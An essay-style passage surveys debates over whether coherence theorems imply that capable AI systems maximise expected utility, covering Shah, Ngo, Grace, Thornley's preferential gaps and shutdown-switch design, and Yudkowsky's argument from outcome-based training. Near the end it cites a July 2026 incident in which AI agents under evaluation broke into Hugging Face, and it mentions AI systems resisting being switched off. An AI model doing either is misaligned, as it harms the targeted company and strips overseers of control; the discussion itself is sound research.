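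Suppose first that utilities attach to *world-trajectories*, the possible complete histories of the universe. The trip is then coherent for an agent that likes going round in a circle. Any other behaviour is coherent too, because some function gives the highest utility to the trajectories that contain it. Yudkowsky can't have meant this, because he uses the trip as an example of incoherence.

Suppose instead that utilities attach to *world-states*, snapshots of the universe at one moment. If the agent pays to move from each city to the next, each city must have a higher utility than the one before, which is impossible in a circle. But limiting utilities to world-states also excludes reasonable aims. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be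 lost or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish. She wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo adds that most people care somewhat about how they act as well as the results, and that no theorem requires an agent to care only about states.

Even the restriction to states may exclude no behaviour. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is older and has new memories, so she is not in the same state as when she left. As Dreier argued about Maurice's holiday plans, an observer can always find a difference between two options that look the same. We could ignore differences that people consider unimportant, but we can't learn from the theorems which those are. Ngo therefore recommends giving up formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and talking about goal-directedness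 instead, which at least is openly subjective. He has since added a note that he stands by the main point but is no longer confident his two definitions are useful.

One reply on LessWrong is that Ngo's two definitions leave out the cases that matter. Money-pump arguments also work if an agent cares about several future moments, or about a total over some period. They start to fail only if the agent has strong preferences about its own immediate actions. Allowing preferences over several moments or a period accommodates the thousand-year book, but it also accommodates a tourist who wants to visit San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley in turn, for whom the circular trip is no mistake.

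We could exclude the tourist by requiring the agent's utility to be a fixed value for each hour in each city, minus what it spends on fares. It should then go to the best city and stay there. But this would also exclude anyone who gets bored of staying in one city. Any restriction that makes the trip incoherent adds an assumption about what the agent wants.

### Incentives to become coherent

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but thinks Shah's argument is about the wrong question. She cares whether coherence makes some behaviour more likely, which it could do without making any behaviour impossible. She also argues that an agent that looks coherent from outside can still be incoherent, because its actual preferences may conflict.

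She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other have their way. The second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

Her other example is an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym:

| Step | Weekly price | What the owner gets |
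|---|---|---|
| Buys a basic membership | $5 | The gym |
| Accepts an upgrade | $7 | The gym and morning classes |
| Accepts a discount | $6 | The gym, in the evenings only |

The owner now pays a dollar more for a worse membership. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence, or it might simply enjoy agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these aims differently at each step, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions.

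Grace describes three ways such pressure could act. An agent could correct its own preferences, its designers or a selection process could correct them, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with fewer conflicts. An agent that used to trade a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will probably look more goal-directed.

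This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the agent has preferences apart from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't always clear what counts as a preference, and suggests looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. A commenter objected that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's argument still applies. The objection matters less if we can look inside the system, because we could then find out whether one part of the program overrides another, just as we could learn about the second couple by listening to them.

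Grace doesn't claim the pressure is strong. Evolution and culture haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make Allais's choices. She also isn't sure that, by its own standards, an incoherent agent would always want to reform. Another AI Impacts page concludes only that systems that are already minimally goal-directed face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals. This claim is much weaker than the original argument's, which was supposed to apply to any capable agent.

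### What the theorems say about losses

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against the first premise. He examines the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it and finds that none implies that an agent without an expected utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
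|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms have an expected utility representation | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor losses |
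| Complete class theorem | A strategy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent that avoids dominated choices maximises expected utility. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, taking nothing is worth 0 and 6, and taking a leaky umbrella is worth 4 and 2. The good umbrella is best if rain is likely enough, and taking nothing is best if it isn't. The good umbrella dominates the leaky one because it is worth more in either weather, so the leaky one is never best, whatever the probability of rain. But this example assigns a number to every result, so it assumes that the agent can compare them all.

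Omohundro claimed in a 2007 paper to derive expected utility maximisation from an agent's need to avoid dominated choices. Thornley objects that the derivation overlooks the completeness and continuity axioms. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid circular preferences and still not rank all its options.

According to Thornley, Shah regards the mistake about the theorems as harmless. Both accept that the complete class theorem supports the premise for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. They therefore disagree about whether we can assume completeness.

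### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always has to choose something. An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent, which means that it regards each as at least as good as the other. Or it may have a *preferential gap*, which means that it regards neither as at least as good as the other. If it has to choose between two such options, it can pick arbitrarily.

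We can test whether a lack of preference is indifference by making one option slightly better, which philosophers call *sweetening* it. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot and she then prefers it, she was indifferent. Suppose she also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference. In that case she was not indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

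A gap can also show up in choices. She might be willing to take either one when offered the egg and the album, and either one when offered the album and the egg with a dollar, but never take the egg alone when she could have the egg with a dollar. No utility function fits this pattern. The customer who violated Sen's expansion condition chose in the same way among tea, coffee and water.

### A money pump that doesn't force a loss

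Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book that defends all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms with such arguments. In Thornley's example, the owner of the egg and a dollar faces two choices:

1. She can keep the egg and the dollar, or give up both for the album.
2. If she took the album, she can keep it or swap it for the egg alone.

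She has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so she might swap both times and end up with the egg alone, when she could have had the egg and a dollar.

However, she doesn't have to make both swaps, because she can keep the album at the second step without acting against any of her preferences. In the fruit example, by contrast, the agent strictly prefers what it gets in every trade to what it gives up.

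Thornley proposes a general policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it turned down earlier. Under this policy, she won't accept the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album. He argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump against incomplete preferences, and never requires it to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades it will face, and can work out in advance what it would do at later steps.

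The policy never conflicts with her preferences. Suppose she can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. She goes on only if at least one of them isn't strictly worse than A, since otherwise she would foresee this and take A. Now suppose B is worse than A, so the policy forbids B and leaves her with C. This would go against her preferences only if she strictly preferred B to C. But then, since she strictly prefers A to B, she would also strictly prefer A to C by transitivity. Both B and C would be worse than A, so she wouldn't have gone on.

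Thornley adds that an agent without the necessary knowledge or foresight may still lose money, but that loss needn't reflect any fault in its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences either. The conclusions of these arguments also aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will act.

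Thornley's claim that no expected utility function represents an agent with gaps in its preferences is compatible with Shah's claim that one represents any policy, because Thornley is talking about preferences between lotteries and Shah about behaviour. An agent that follows Thornley's policy perfectly still does something after each history, so Shah's function, or the version of it for random choices, represents that behaviour without filling the gaps in the agent's preferences.

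### Replies to Thornley

One critic said Thornley's title was wrong because the theorems he lists are real and relevant to agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. The critic also thought Thornley needed stronger arguments against completeness and against other possible money pumps. Thornley replied that people may use the term "coherence theorems" however they like, but the premise is false under any name. This answers the complaint about the title. The other complaint is about the burden of proof, and Thornley's policy at least gives critics something specific to attack.

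Critics could object that this relies on memory. In a choice between the album and the egg without a dollar, an agent that has already turned down the egg with a dollar must take the album, while an agent that hasn't may take either. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* discusses whether capable systems would have preferences that depend on the past in this way. One speaker says that competition keeps successful systems from being drained of resources but gives them no comparable reason to avoid path-dependence. The other replies that path-dependence could make them pass up free gains.

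For example, suppose an agent owns the egg alone and trades only for things it strictly prefers. It refuses to swap the egg for the album, and so misses a free dollar, because the trader would then have given it the egg and a dollar for the album. But this agent refuses more trades than Thornley's policy requires. If it had known about the second offer, it could have made both swaps, since it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. If it didn't know, an agent with complete preferences that ranked the egg above the album would have missed the dollar too. The example shows that an agent can miss out on money by refusing to trade across a gap in its preferences, but not that having the gap is enough to make it miss out.

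Another objection is that Thornley attacks a weak version of the argument. He answers that this version was prominent for a long time, and that its mistake has practical consequences. Researchers have tried to design an AI system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which usually have some preference about whether anyone presses the off switch. He hopes that agents with incomplete preferences could be useful without interfering with the switch. This approach could not work if every capable agent had to have complete preferences.

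### Training on outcomes

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post. He thought the objection about histories missed how his argument works in practice. An AI system could in principle prefer histories that contain circular trades, but developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning, usually in environments that score later outcomes. Strategies that trade in circles score worse, so training would eliminate such a preference. Evolution does something similar, which is why most organisms usually behave as if they had ranked desires.

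As evidence, he cited a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that the agents would have been too incoherent to succeed if they had developed arbitrary preferences about each small decision.

The incident is good evidence that trained systems can pursue an outcome through many steps, which a twitching robot can't do. It is much weaker evidence that an expected utility function represents them. The owner of the egg could also plan a burglary, and we can't tell from the break-in whether the agents had preferential gaps or would have satisfied independence.

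A defender of Shah's post answered that Yudkowsky's argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough on its own. An agent might want only to take random actions without planning ahead, and the most competent way to satisfy that desire is harmless. The defender said that training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, but that no theorem about preferences implies developers will train AIs this way. That is a prediction about what developers will do.

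The second part has content once we grant the first. Suppose a robot can move freely between rooms at every step, but always stays in the room it starts in. If it cares only about where it ends up, staying in the attic is optimal only if the attic is at least as good as the kitchen, and staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the reverse is true. So the policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. A robot that cares about histories could stay put for many other reasons.

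Part of the dispute was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another commenter wanted the term to cover the claim about training as well, and thought the title of Shah's post had misled people. The defender replied that it had always meant arguments about how an agent should satisfy its own preferences, whatever they are. They disagreed less about the future than this dispute suggests. The defender strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks that, without a proof that they must, it may be possible to design a safer system.

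The defender also described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much fake money they finish with, but love making prices briefly show their favourite funny numbers. Anyone could easily profit from them, and they wouldn't mind. The opposing commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave coherently. Selection could work this way without anyone wanting to be coherent, but only if money determines who continues to influence prices. Even then, the students who lost their money would still want the same things as before.

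Unlike this market, training can change the agent itself. A numerical score ranks every pair of outcomes, so an agent that picks arbitrarily between two outcomes with different scores will sometimes lose points. Training can therefore discourage gaps even when no money pump could exploit them, which bears on Thornley's argument. But this incentive comes from the developers' choice of a complete ranking, and it is absent when two outcomes have the same score or when a choice never comes up in training.
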